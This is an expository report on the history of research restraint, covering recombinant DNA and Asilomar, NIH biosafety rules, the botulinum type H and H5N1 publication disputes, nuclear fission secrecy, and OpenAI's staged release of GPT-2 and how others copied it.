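The safety record also provided the least evidence about the experiments that might have been most dangerous. Some of these were prohibited, and researchers did others behind strong barriers. For the work done behind barriers, years without an accident could mean either that the danger was small or that the precautions worked. The evidence was better for ordinary work with K12, because NIH relaxed its requirements in several steps and no known harm followed. Each step exposed more people to the organisms under weaker containment, so the later years were a better test of the strain's safety than the earlier ones.

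### Were the fears of 1975 reasonable?

Grace finds wide agreement that recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe, but continuing disagreement over whether scientists should have known this in 1975. The organisers had allowed for the possibility that it would prove safe. Someone who expects an experiment to be harmless can still want it contained if an unlikely accident would be serious enough.

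The best evidence that the scientists should have known better is Fredrickson's remark about the missing experts on infection. Some of the knowledge that reassured NIH at Falmouth in 1977 already existed in another discipline in 1975. Scientists also knew from experience that mutant organisms tend to be feeble. But Grace notes that they did not yet know how often DNA moves between species in nature. That discovery made the laboratory's combinations look much less strange.

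Among the participants, Boyer and Stanley N. Cohen later criticised the process, while Berg continued to defend it. He told Grace that scientists had earned public trust by drawing attention to dangers in their own work and making a personal sacrifice. Fredrickson conceded that people might one day regard the affair as "a social aberration", but he called its beginnings honourable and blamed the trouble on the overreaction that followed.

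Grace is wary of relying on today's scientists to judge whether the concern was worth acting on. They have forty more years of discoveries, but she doesn't see why they would reason better about uncertainty than their predecessors did. Most of the relevant scientists at the time thought the concern was worth acting on, so she tentatively supposes that they were right. Their view is modest support, because they were also deciding how much inconvenience to accept in their own laboratories.

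The precautions would have been reasonable only if they could have reduced the harm, and Grace is less confident about that. She imagines dangerous organisms escaping about once a month until better procedures halve the chance. This would halve the harm if the organisms caused brief stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, it would delay the disaster by only about a month. The Asilomar rules would probably have helped with moderate hazards, but they were not designed for a danger that allowed no failures.

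The seven-month moratorium, which began before anyone had assembled the evidence, is easier to defend than the thirty months in which the Guidelines barely changed. By the end of the summer of 1977, experts agreed that NIH's rules for the most common strain were too strict, but NIH took another year and a half to act.

### The committees that remained

As NIH gave up detailed control, it passed much of the work to institutional biosafety committees, the local bodies that review experiments at each university or company. The 1978 revision required every committee to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Talbot reports that 51 companies had voluntarily registered their committees with NIH by 1983.

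Local committees can be stricter than the national rules. The University of Oregon requires researchers to register experiments that NIH exempts, including cloning in K12, and advises anyone unsure which category their work falls under to register it. Registration is a much lighter burden than the air locks of 1976, but it still restricts work that NIH exempted in 1981.

Inertia may explain why the precautions lasted, but some were useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church told Grace that better physical safety in laboratories was among Asilomar's most important results. The new rules forced newcomers from other fields to learn how to handle microbes. A university would have good reason to keep that training even after it stopped worrying about tumour genes in gut bacteria.

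NIH's advisory committee continued by taking on a new subject. It had started with 14 members, all scientists. The 1978 revision enlarged it to 25 and required at least six to have expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. In 1990, after the committee's review, NIH approved its first experiment in human gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. Human genetic engineering, which the Asilomar organisers had kept off their agenda fifteen years earlier, was becoming the committee's main concern.

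The committee then began to give up this work as well. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), the committee shortened the review of routine trials in 1994. A year later it left all but the novel trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had legal authority over them. In July 1996 the NIH director proposed abolishing the committee and transferring its remaining approval powers to the FDA.

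Of the 61 public comments that addressed abolition, 41 opposed it. Industry mostly supported abolition, while patient groups, consumer groups and most academics who commented wanted to keep the committee. Opponents argued that the committee helped maintain public confidence and that the FDA did not routinely consider ethics. Respondents split almost evenly on removing the committee's power to approve trials, with 23 in favour and 24 against. The director decided to keep the committee as a place for public discussion, cut it from 25 members to 15, and propose ending its approval power.

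NIH justified removing that power by saying that it duplicated the FDA's work and that people often mistook NIH's approval on safety grounds for a scientific endorsement of weak trials. The committee's defenders cited trust and ethical debate, neither of which depended on the hazards that had led to the committee's creation.

NIH later stopped the committee's reviews of individual gene therapy trials too. In 2019 it renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, according to *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov.

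### A wider replacement for the Guidelines

On 9 September 2025, NIH began its Biosafety Modernization Initiative, a reform of its laboratory safety rules (NIH 2025). It released a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a page on the current rules, states that the Guidelines will remain in place until a final policy replaces them. The new policy would take effect six months after final publication, so on NIH's proposed schedule the Guidelines will last until at least spring 2027.

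The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would end the special status of recombinant DNA. The current Guidelines apply when a researcher has joined or synthesised genetic material. The new policy would cover any laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves disease-causing microbes, genetically modified cells or organisms, toxins, or prions (misfolded proteins that can spread). It would therefore cover unmodified pathogens from nature, which the Guidelines leave out, as well as engineered ones. It would exclude genetically modified plants, which the Guidelines now cover.

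The draft policy would simplify the approval of low-risk work. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), biosafety committees cannot delegate their reviews under the current rules, but the draft would let one member, or a few, approve several classes of research, including work with modified microbes that do not cause disease in healthy adults. Committees could also lower containment for moderately hazardous microbes without asking NIH.

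The comparison does not explain what would happen to the existing exemptions. A modified laboratory strain could fall within a class that needs delegated approval, but only if the research also carries a potential risk to health. Some of the cloning NIH exempted in 1981 could again need advance permission, depending on how NIH interprets that condition.

Other parts of the draft would add obligations. Institutions would have to publish their incident reports, including those too minor to send to NIH. To study what goes wrong in laboratories, a new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports to punish an institution unless someone had caught an infection or an organism had escaped. The proposal comes half a century after the first Guidelines, and it suggests that NIH still knows less about near misses than it would like, despite the long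 record without a known disaster.

### Botulinum "type H"

Scientists in other fields have withheld results or stopped experiments because of a feared hazard. In 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, in bacteria from a sick infant. Existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise it. The researchers named it type H and published their findings without the toxin's gene sequence, which they intended to withhold until a treatment was available.

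The restriction lasted less than two years. By 2015 other government researchers had made the sequence public, and tests at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had shown that an existing antitoxin fully neutralised the new toxin, a hybrid of known types.

The original researchers had based their secrecy on one claim that a laboratory could test, that no treatment worked. The NIH Guidelines covered thousands of experiments and several kinds of harm, so they never had such a simple condition for ending. But outsiders could not check the claim about type H from the published papers alone. They needed the bacterium or the withheld sequence, which made it harder to find out that the secrecy was unnecessary.

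### The bird flu experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. That December a US government advisory board recommended that journals omit the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which they extended to about a year.

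The advice to omit details lasted little more than three months. The board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March 2012 and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by that summer. Nobody had shown that the viruses were harmless, but the board had received clarifications about the results and accepted that the results might help people watch for dangerous strains in birds. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the details only to those who needed them.

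Restrictions on the experiments themselves kept returning. After a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding in October 2014 for work that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such proposals. As at Asilomar, officials let the work resume because they had agreed on precautions, although the risk was still in dispute.

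In July 2026 the government went beyond a pause and banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could give a biological agent certain harmful properties with serious consequences for society. The policy carries out an executive order and replaces rules built around a short list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). Research that only might meet the definition can still receive funding after a stricter review (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026).

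Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He is a long-standing critic of this research and welcomes the policy, so his reading may be broader than the one adopted by funding agencies, which have up to 120 days to issue their own instructions. Meanwhile, NIH is keeping its pause on all projects it has identified as potentially dangerous under the order.

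The results published in 2012, by contrast, have been available for fourteen years. Although the government could stop funding new experiments long after the first ones, it could not withdraw the papers.

### Secrecy over nuclear fission

Physicists had tried to restrict publication much earlier, over a hazard that proved real. At the start of 1939 they learned that a uranium nucleus could split and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, saw that the process might make a bomb possible and urged colleagues in several countries to keep related results from Nazi Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published its results that spring. Others then saw little point in withholding theirs, and the first attempt failed within months.

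Szilard's effort to keep fission research secret succeeded in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. The American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journals sent papers on fission, and authors agreed to delay publication when it advised them to. The secrecy inadvertently alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

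By then the US government had taken over responsibility for secrecy from the scientists. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released part of the information in an official report on how the bomb had been developed. The bomb's existence was no longer a secret, and officials wanted to define what scientists could discuss in public. Over the next decade the government declassified much more, largely to promote nuclear power.

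The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the design of atomic weapons secret. It restricted information about making them from the moment anyone produced it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Breit's committee had relied on authors' consent, but the rules that replaced it carried criminal penalties, and a version of them is still law.

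## Why did OpenAI release GPT-2 in stages, and what happened?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because its staff feared that people would use the model to produce convincing false text cheaply, and wanted to set a precedent before more capable models arrived. It published the largest version last, on 5 November 2019, almost nine months after announcing it. By then, three other groups had published models of similar quality.

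### The announcement and the four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of eight million web pages. Given an opening, the model could continue in the same style for a page or more. In one sample, OpenAI's researchers gave it two sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and it continued with a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz exploring the valley. But getting a good sample took a few tries. Even on familiar topics, the model wrote reasonable text only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

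On 14 February 2019, OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a small version of GPT-2, with the code for generating text from it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared fake news, impersonation, abusive posts and automated spam.

OpenAI described its decision to limit the release of GPT-2 as an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", though people often remember it as having called the model "too dangerous to release". It conceded that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also mentioned that people in biotechnology and computer security had long debated such questions.

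In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did not commit to releasing more versions. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next version.

| Date in 2019 | Weights | OpenAI's stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A much smaller model for researchers to experiment with |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar, and the risk of misuse was well below that of the largest version |
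| 20 August | 774 million | Research with partners and other developers since the May release, still under way |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, no strong evidence of misuse, and a wish to complete the test |

OpenAI at first reported the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. From May it also offered the two largest versions to selected researchers. By August it had named four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. A legal agreement barred partners from passing the model on or using it for anything other than their research.

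### Why OpenAI held the model back

Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, reconstructs the decision from interviews with OpenAI staff and other AI researchers, most of them under pseudonyms. Some of the thinking predated GPT-2. In 2018 several OpenAI employees co-wrote a report on malicious uses of AI, which raised the possibility of delaying or withholding some publications. In its charter, published soon afterwards, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published. An OpenAI employee who co-wrote the report told Shevlane that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to do something about them.

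A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that employees tried out GPT-2 during 2018 and began to think of it as "deep fakes for text". Some people urged Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. The model kept improving as training continued. Around the end of the year, Cameron used it in an airport to generate fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, then posted samples for colleagues, noting which had come out on the first attempt. The colleagues became much more alarmed.

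This fear was based on how good the text looked to people who worked with language models. OpenAI had no study of whether the text would mislead ordinary readers or whether propagandists needed it. As late as April 2019, one of Cameron's colleagues warned that the company was far from having enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions.

OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron expected progress to keep accelerating and thought that developers had to start changing their habits while the stakes were low to be ready in five years, when it would matter. OpenAI's staff asked themselves, "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" The charter and the February announcement both contain the same idea, so OpenAI did not invent it afterwards. Interviewees in 2020 might otherwise have been tempted to supply a far-sighted motive, since the feared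 wave of fake news had not come by then.

Cameron also expected Google to publish something similar soon. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related design, Transformer-XL, and listed generating "realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff wanted to speak first and influence how people discussed the technology. If Google was about to release a comparable model, OpenAI could not keep the ability from anyone for long, so the expectation makes more sense as a reason to set a precedent quickly than as a reason to withhold GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

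### Four attempts to match GPT-2

To reproduce a model, a team needs the code, the training data and enough computing power. OpenAI's paper and the part of the code it published gave teams much of what they needed to write the rest, and anyone could collect similar text from the web. Computing power was the main obstacle. Shevlane puts the cost of training GPT-2 at $25,000 to $50,000, while researchers at the software company Salesforce estimated $250,000.

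The first challenge came in late May from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Their model, Grover, generated news articles from a headline and a web address, which made it easier to steer than GPT-2. Readers rated its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team finished the project in under two months.

Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, thought that withholding models, as OpenAI had done, was more dangerous than releasing them. He feared that adversaries would build such models anyway and that researchers who had never been able to study one would have no defence. His team had trained versions of Grover to recognise machine-written news, and he considered them a good enough defence for the time being. He still held back the largest generator because he knew that colleagues thought it dangerous and he did not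 want to "rub people the wrong way". But he gave it to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names online, and his team published the training code. In September the team released the largest version to everyone, on the grounds that similar models were already available.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used some $43,000 worth of free computing from Google. He distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also attracted him, and he told Shevlane it was "much cooler to do something scary".

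Leahy wrote to OpenAI and spoke the next day to Jack Clark, its head of policy, who explained how a state might use such a model and described Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the risks more seriously after the call but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that it was important for developers to be able to take their time over a worrying model without others ridiculing or undercutting them. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to be known as the first person to break that norm.

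His copy turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so withholding it deprived people of little. Of OpenAI's two motives, only one persuaded this sceptic to hold back. Detailed evidence of possible harm did not convince him, but the argument from precedent did, and it came from someone outside the company.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a model of the same size as the largest GPT-2. On standard tests it generally scored slightly below the largest GPT-2 and above the 774-million-parameter version. The students had originally wanted to study GPT-2 but had not obtained access. They also wanted researchers to have an open model to compare later ones with, and they presented their copy as a test of how easily an attacker could replicate GPT-2.

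Google had given them computing worth $500,000. They used it to train ten models, but the first was the best, and Gokaslan thought most of the computing was wasted. He estimated that a person willing to wait more than a month could train one model for under $10,000. His figure is so far below the others partly because it covers a single run by someone who already knows what works.

Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Critics had doubted that GPT-2 was much use to propagandists, because propagandists could not easily control what it wrote. CTRL let users specify a style, such as posts on a conspiracy-theory forum. The Salesforce researchers argued that publishing the model would let others reproduce their results and give defenders the tools they needed. They consulted the Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and non-profit groups, but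 not OpenAI's policy team.

They also rejected voluntary restraint in principle. In a companion paper, some of the same researchers argued that a model's effects depend largely on the people who later adapt it, and that adapting it can cost almost nothing. They estimated that further training a comparable Google model on a reading task cost about $3. They also argued that scientists can't be expected to step back from the momentum of their own work and regulate themselves. Shevlane finds this close to circular, because the researchers gave scientists' supposed inability to hold back as a reason for not holding back.

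### Why coordination was hard

OpenAI could delay the spread of models like GPT-2 only if everyone else able to build one also waited. Shevlane argues that the organisation of AI research made this unlikely. At one major conference in 2020, more than 1,000 papers came from nearly 500 organisations. Universities contributed to most of the papers, and they have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Researchers' careers depend on publishing, so even OpenAI's claim that the model was risky became an attractive subject for research, and responding to it usually meant building another model.

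Researchers also had trouble agreeing that GPT-2 had crossed any threshold, because progress in the field comes in small steps. One critic mocked the decision on Twitter by noting that GPT-2 had improved the record on a standard test of word prediction by only 0.8 points. OpenAI reported that the score on that test fell from 18.3 to 17.5, where lower is better, but the improvement on another test, LAMBADA, was much larger, from 99 to 8.6. Neither test measures how easily the text could deceive a reader, so a laboratory that wanted to justify a delay had no accepted measure to cite.

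Commercial competition made copying cheaper. Every copy described above relied on Google's cloud computers. Gokaslan said Google wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its chips so that others who built on the work would have to rent them. After the publicity around Leahy, Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. The chip maker Nvidia, which had a similar interest, published code in August for training an even larger model, Megatron, on its own hardware, but withheld the trained model.

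OpenAI undermined its own restrictions by limiting access so tightly. When Zellers's group applied to study GPT-2, OpenAI offered it only a demonstration of one of the smaller versions, and the group could not change how the model chose its words. OpenAI's method picked each word from a short list of the most likely candidates, which made the text unnaturally predictable and easy for a program to detect. Zellers's group wanted to test a method that was harder to detect, as an adversary would, so it built its own model. Shevlane directly links the restricted access to the copies that undermined the restriction. Wider access would also have carried a risk, because each additional recipient could have leaked the weights.

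Despite these obstacles, several groups did wait. Hugging Face, which was then developing a chatbot, trained its own version of GPT-2 and said in May that it would not release a bigger one before OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from OpenAI's work. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard University trained a model almost as large as GPT-2 and did not publish it. Most of those who waited were companies. Shevlane suggests this is because companies can block a publication through internal review and employ lawyers, policy staff and press officers who worry about the consequences.

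Reluctance to discuss unpublished work made coordination harder even among companies. OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they concerned proprietary systems and nobody knew whom to contact at other organisations. At a dinner that OpenAI organised with the Partnership on AI in March 2019, researchers and managers had failed to agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them.

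### What OpenAI learned between stages

OpenAI looked for evidence on whether people believed the text, whether software could detect it and whether anyone was misusing it.

Researchers at Cornell tested whether readers found GPT-2's articles credible. In one group, 72 per cent did, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had chosen which samples to show, as a propagandist might, so the 72 per cent reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI reported in November that, for the final release, Cornell had compared the credibility of the model's versions on a ten-point scale.

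| Version | Credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI reasoned that the largest model was safer to release because it raised the credibility score by only 0.19 points over the previous version, compared with 0.65 for the step before. But a propagandist could gain more than credibility. In May OpenAI had said that people could get coherent text more easily from the largest model than from the 355-million-parameter version. A larger model might therefore spare a propagandist many failed attempts even if readers found its articles hardly more believable, and a survey of finished articles would not measure that benefit. OpenAI's argument also depended on its own decision to release an intermediate version in August. The largest model scored 0.84 points higher than the largest version public before then.

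The work on detection was less encouraging. In August OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate, whereas existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. By November its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, it would catch 95 of those and wrongly flag 495 human posts. At 99.9 per cent accuracy for both kinds of writing, it would catch nearly all the machine-written posts and wrongly flag about ten human ones.

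OpenAI found that larger models wrote text that was harder to detect, and that training a model further on a particular kind of text made detection less accurate. It concluded that detectors would have to work alongside human judgement and information about where a text came from. It published its detector with the final model to help researchers, while admitting that publication would also help people evade the detector.

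Middlebury's researchers showed that GPT-2 could be misused by training versions of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, which then generated propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI looked for signs of real misuse and found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

That is weak evidence about the largest model. OpenAI could not see what people did with the weights they downloaded, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The 774-million-parameter version had been public for only eleven weeks. Before August, would-be propagandists could download only versions that OpenAI considered much less useful to them.

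The evidence does not seem to have determined the timetable. In August, OpenAI wrote that the research on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models", but in the same post it released a model more than twice the size of the last. The company said that misuse or a partner's findings could still change its plan, but nothing it found led it to stop. The spread of similar models had more influence. OpenAI publicly cited it in May, and Cameron told Shevlane that it contributed to the final release. In its public explanation in November, however, OpenAI said that although others had released larger models since August, it was continuing its staged release to give the field a complete example of one.

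### Hype and futility

University researchers already resented company laboratories for marketing their papers and collecting a disproportionate share of citations, and this resentment contributed to the suspicion of hype that Zachary Lipton had voiced. OpenAI had also let journalists try GPT-2 before most scientists could. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn of a new danger without seeming to claim credit for a breakthrough, since the same new ability may justify both the warning and the claim. He cannot rule out from his interviews that OpenAI enjoyed the attention, but the company had other reasons, which it had written down the year before.

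Whatever OpenAI intended, the attention gave GPT-2 the mystique that drew Leahy to copy it and made the model an obvious subject for anyone hoping to publish a paper. A quieter delay might have lasted longer, but it would not have helped start the public debate that OpenAI wanted.

Lipton also charged that withholding the model was futile. An assistant professor at New York University predicted that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two. The speed of the Grover project suggests that he was roughly right about the difficulty. But although at least five groups had the ability by August, none released a model equal to the largest GPT-2 for anyone to download until 22 August. The critics had paid more attention to whether others could copy the model than to whether they would publish the copy.

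Some objections did not depend on a forecast. Several researchers told Shevlane that governments, not scientists, should deal with misuse, because only governments can punish it. One senior researcher could not imagine a model that was harmful on balance, because he regarded models as knowledge and knowledge as beneficial. Shevlane answers that a model is also a working tool and that its makers often understand little about how it works. The first objection is stronger, but governments had no rules for such models in 2019, and a laboratory that published at once would have left them no time to write any.

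Other commentators were less categorical. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching organisation fast.ai, set out a case for release because few people had argued it carefully, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended the company. It conceded that Photoshop had made fake images possible long before, but argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

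Whittlestone and Ovadya's account suggests that the critics were defending more openness than the field practised. Few researchers always published complete working systems, and many left out data, code or models for practical or commercial reasons. OpenAI's choice was unusual mainly because the company announced it and gave a different reason.

### How much time did the delay buy?

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that it took about four to seven months for a model similar to the largest GPT-2 to become available for a malicious actor to download. The dates support his estimate. From late May, three and a half months after the announcement, a person with a plausible name and perhaps a university address could probably have obtained the largest Grover by email. The Brown copy, which required no pretence to obtain, appeared a little over six months after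 the announcement, and two more models followed in September. OpenAI's final wait, from late August to November, therefore did not stop malicious actors from getting a similar model.

The estimate applies only to people who would download a model but not train one. A government or a well-funded propaganda operation could have paid to train its own copy at any time during 2019. The delay did limit small-time spammers, but only slightly, because the 355-million-parameter version was available from May and readers found its text only somewhat less credible than the full model's.

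It is less clear what anyone gained from those months. Researchers produced surveys, detectors and the studies by OpenAI's partners, which would have taken longer to arrange after an immediate release. But detection, the defence that received the most attention, still fell well short of OpenAI's own standard when the company published the full model. The defences were therefore not ready for a seriously dangerous model, and if GPT-2 posed little danger, the delay prevented little harm.

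The effect on other developers may have lasted longer. In early 2020, Google withheld the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot, citing concerns about safety and bias, and Microsoft did not share a 17-billion-parameter language model. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to worries raised by GPT-2, but he had a motive to see OpenAI's influence there. Shevlane could not get interviews with the teams involved.

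A member of OpenAI's policy team was more critical of staged release, telling Shevlane that a laboratory that spends millions of dollars on a model and then uploads the weights loses its only chance to shape how people use it. When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private.

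## How did the recombinant DNA precedent enter arguments about AI?

AI researchers who cited the recombinant DNA scientists mostly did so as evidence that a field can prepare for its own dangers, and seldom as a reason to withhold a model. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it referred to biotechnology in a single sentence and did not mention recombinant DNA. The 1970s rules on recombinant DNA research had more practical influence through the safety levels that biology laboratories use. Anthropic modeled its 2023 rules for training and releasing AI on those levels.

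The 1974 letter is a direct precedent for pausing research, but not for withholding a finished product, because its signatories asked colleagues to defer experiments and put no limits on publication.

### A test case for early preparation

Katja Grace wrote a case study of Asilomar in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where a researcher later persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his copy of GPT-2. She wanted to know whether people preparing for the dangers of advanced AI were attempting something that rarely succeeds. After talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, she chose six features that made such work look unpromising and checked whether the Asilomar effort had shared them. If it had succeeded despite sharing them, they would be a weaker reason for pessimism about preparing for AI.

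| Feature that made AI safety work look unpromising | Did Asilomar share it? |
|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Partly: the organisms would be new, but gloves and quarantine were familiar defences |
| Few respected scientists are worried | No: leading molecular biologists ran the effort |
| The prediction depends on complicated reasoning | Yes: scientists relied on intuition and speculation that crossed several disciplines |
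| The remedy is of little use if the danger is unreal | Mostly: better laboratory safety was the main exception |
| There are few chances to learn from mistakes | Yes: nobody could easily recall an escaped organism |
| People must act fifteen years or more in advance | No: researchers were already planning the experiments |

Asilomar differed most from AI safety work in how far off the dangers were. David Baltimore told Grace that the participants had spent little time on dangers five or more years away, because they were busy with what was already possible. Asilomar is therefore poor evidence that anyone can prepare for a danger decades ahead, which is what most AI safety researchers were trying to do in 2015. It is more relevant to a company deciding what to do with a model it has already built.

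Grace was assessing the prospects of early work on AI risk, not arguing for withholding models. By then Asilomar was already a well-known precedent for science policy. She mentions an attempt at a similar process for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because the main disputes were not scientific.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, the California conference centre where biologists had met to discuss recombinant DNA. The organisers kept only statements that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, and the resulting list of 23 became the Asilomar AI Principles. The institute also borrowed the biologists' idea that leading researchers should agree on norms before serious harm occurs.

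The AI principles are much more general than the biologists' 1975 rules, which matched types of experiment to levels of containment and named some experiments that nobody should do yet. One principle is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that AI systems that can improve themselves should be under strict controls. The principles don't specify which experiments to defer, what precautions would be enough, or when developers should withhold a model, and one of them is that researchers should have a culture of transparency.

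The Asilomar principles for AI had no means of enforcement, which soon drew comment. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) cited the principles as one of two examples of ethical standards for AI and asked what institutions would make such standards more than "mere technological 'greenwash'".

### Two uses of biology in one report

The 2018 report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. It discusses both recombinant DNA and the possibility of withholding AI research, but in separate places, and it doesn't use one to justify the other.

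Near the end, the paper argues that some problems need leaders who can look beyond their own immediate interests, and gives recombinant DNA as one of two examples. At a NATO conference in Garmisch in 1968, computer scientists confronted the growing risks of unreliable software. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists confronted the risks of recombinant DNA. The paper notes that leading researchers played key roles in these efforts, Edsger Dijkstra in software and Paul Berg in biology.

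They also credit the Asilomar conference with promoting a moratorium, but the 1974 letter had already started one, and the conference ended most of it. The error barely weakens their argument about leadership, but it could mislead a reader who wants to know whether Asilomar stopped research or restarted it under rules.

An earlier section, on openness, discusses whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold publication of a finding. Its main precedent is computer security, where a person who discovers a serious flaw usually tells the software's maker and waits for a repair before making the flaw public. It also cites the dispute in biology over gain-of-function research, such as the bird flu experiments of 2011, as a model of the kind of discussion AI researchers should have, without endorsing any particular outcome.

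They proposed several arrangements for further study:

- **Risk assessment before publication.** Researchers would consider what could happen if an ability became widely available, and then decide how much to publish.
- **Central access.** Customers would use a model on the provider's computers, as they now do through API access.
- **Selective sharing.** Developers would give some results only to organisations that met standards of security and ethics, much as in today's trusted access.

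Brundage and colleagues saw risks in these arrangements too. Some people at the workshop thought concentrating power in a few AI providers was a greater danger than misuse. Brundage and colleagues warned companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy that served their commercial interests, and asked any that became less open to explain why in public. They also said AI policymakers should probably avoid copying export controls on cryptography, because cryptography, like AI, consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses.

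### What OpenAI took from biology for GPT-2

Several of the same people worked on the GPT-2 announcement a year later. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark co-wrote both documents, and Dario Amodei, who had attended the Oxford workshop, co-wrote the announcement. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

In the announcement, OpenAI pointed out that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had argued for years over how to publish work that people could clearly misuse. It hoped its decision would serve as a case study for similar discussions in AI.

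That sentence probably doesn't refer to recombinant DNA, because the scientists of 1974 and 1975 were not debating whether to publish. The bird flu dispute fits much better because it was directly about publication, and Brundage and Clark had pointed to gain-of-function research in the earlier report. OpenAI argued only that AI researchers should discuss the question because other fields had done so, not that restrictions in biology had prevented any harm.

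OpenAI relied more on a comparison with computer security. It called its release of the small model "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term for giving software makers time to repair a flaw. The person who found the flaw can publish it once the repair is ready. Nobody could repair people's tendency to believe convincing false text, so the comparison gave OpenAI no way to decide when its own delay should end.

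In the final GPT-2 report, Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then letting them use several models under the same terms, because each agreement with OpenAI's research partners had taken extensive negotiation. They cited a similar arrangement in genomics, where scientists apply to a consortium for access to shared data on psychiatric disorders. This is a biological precedent for restricted access, but it doesn't involve dangerous organisms.

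### Biosafety as a source of designs

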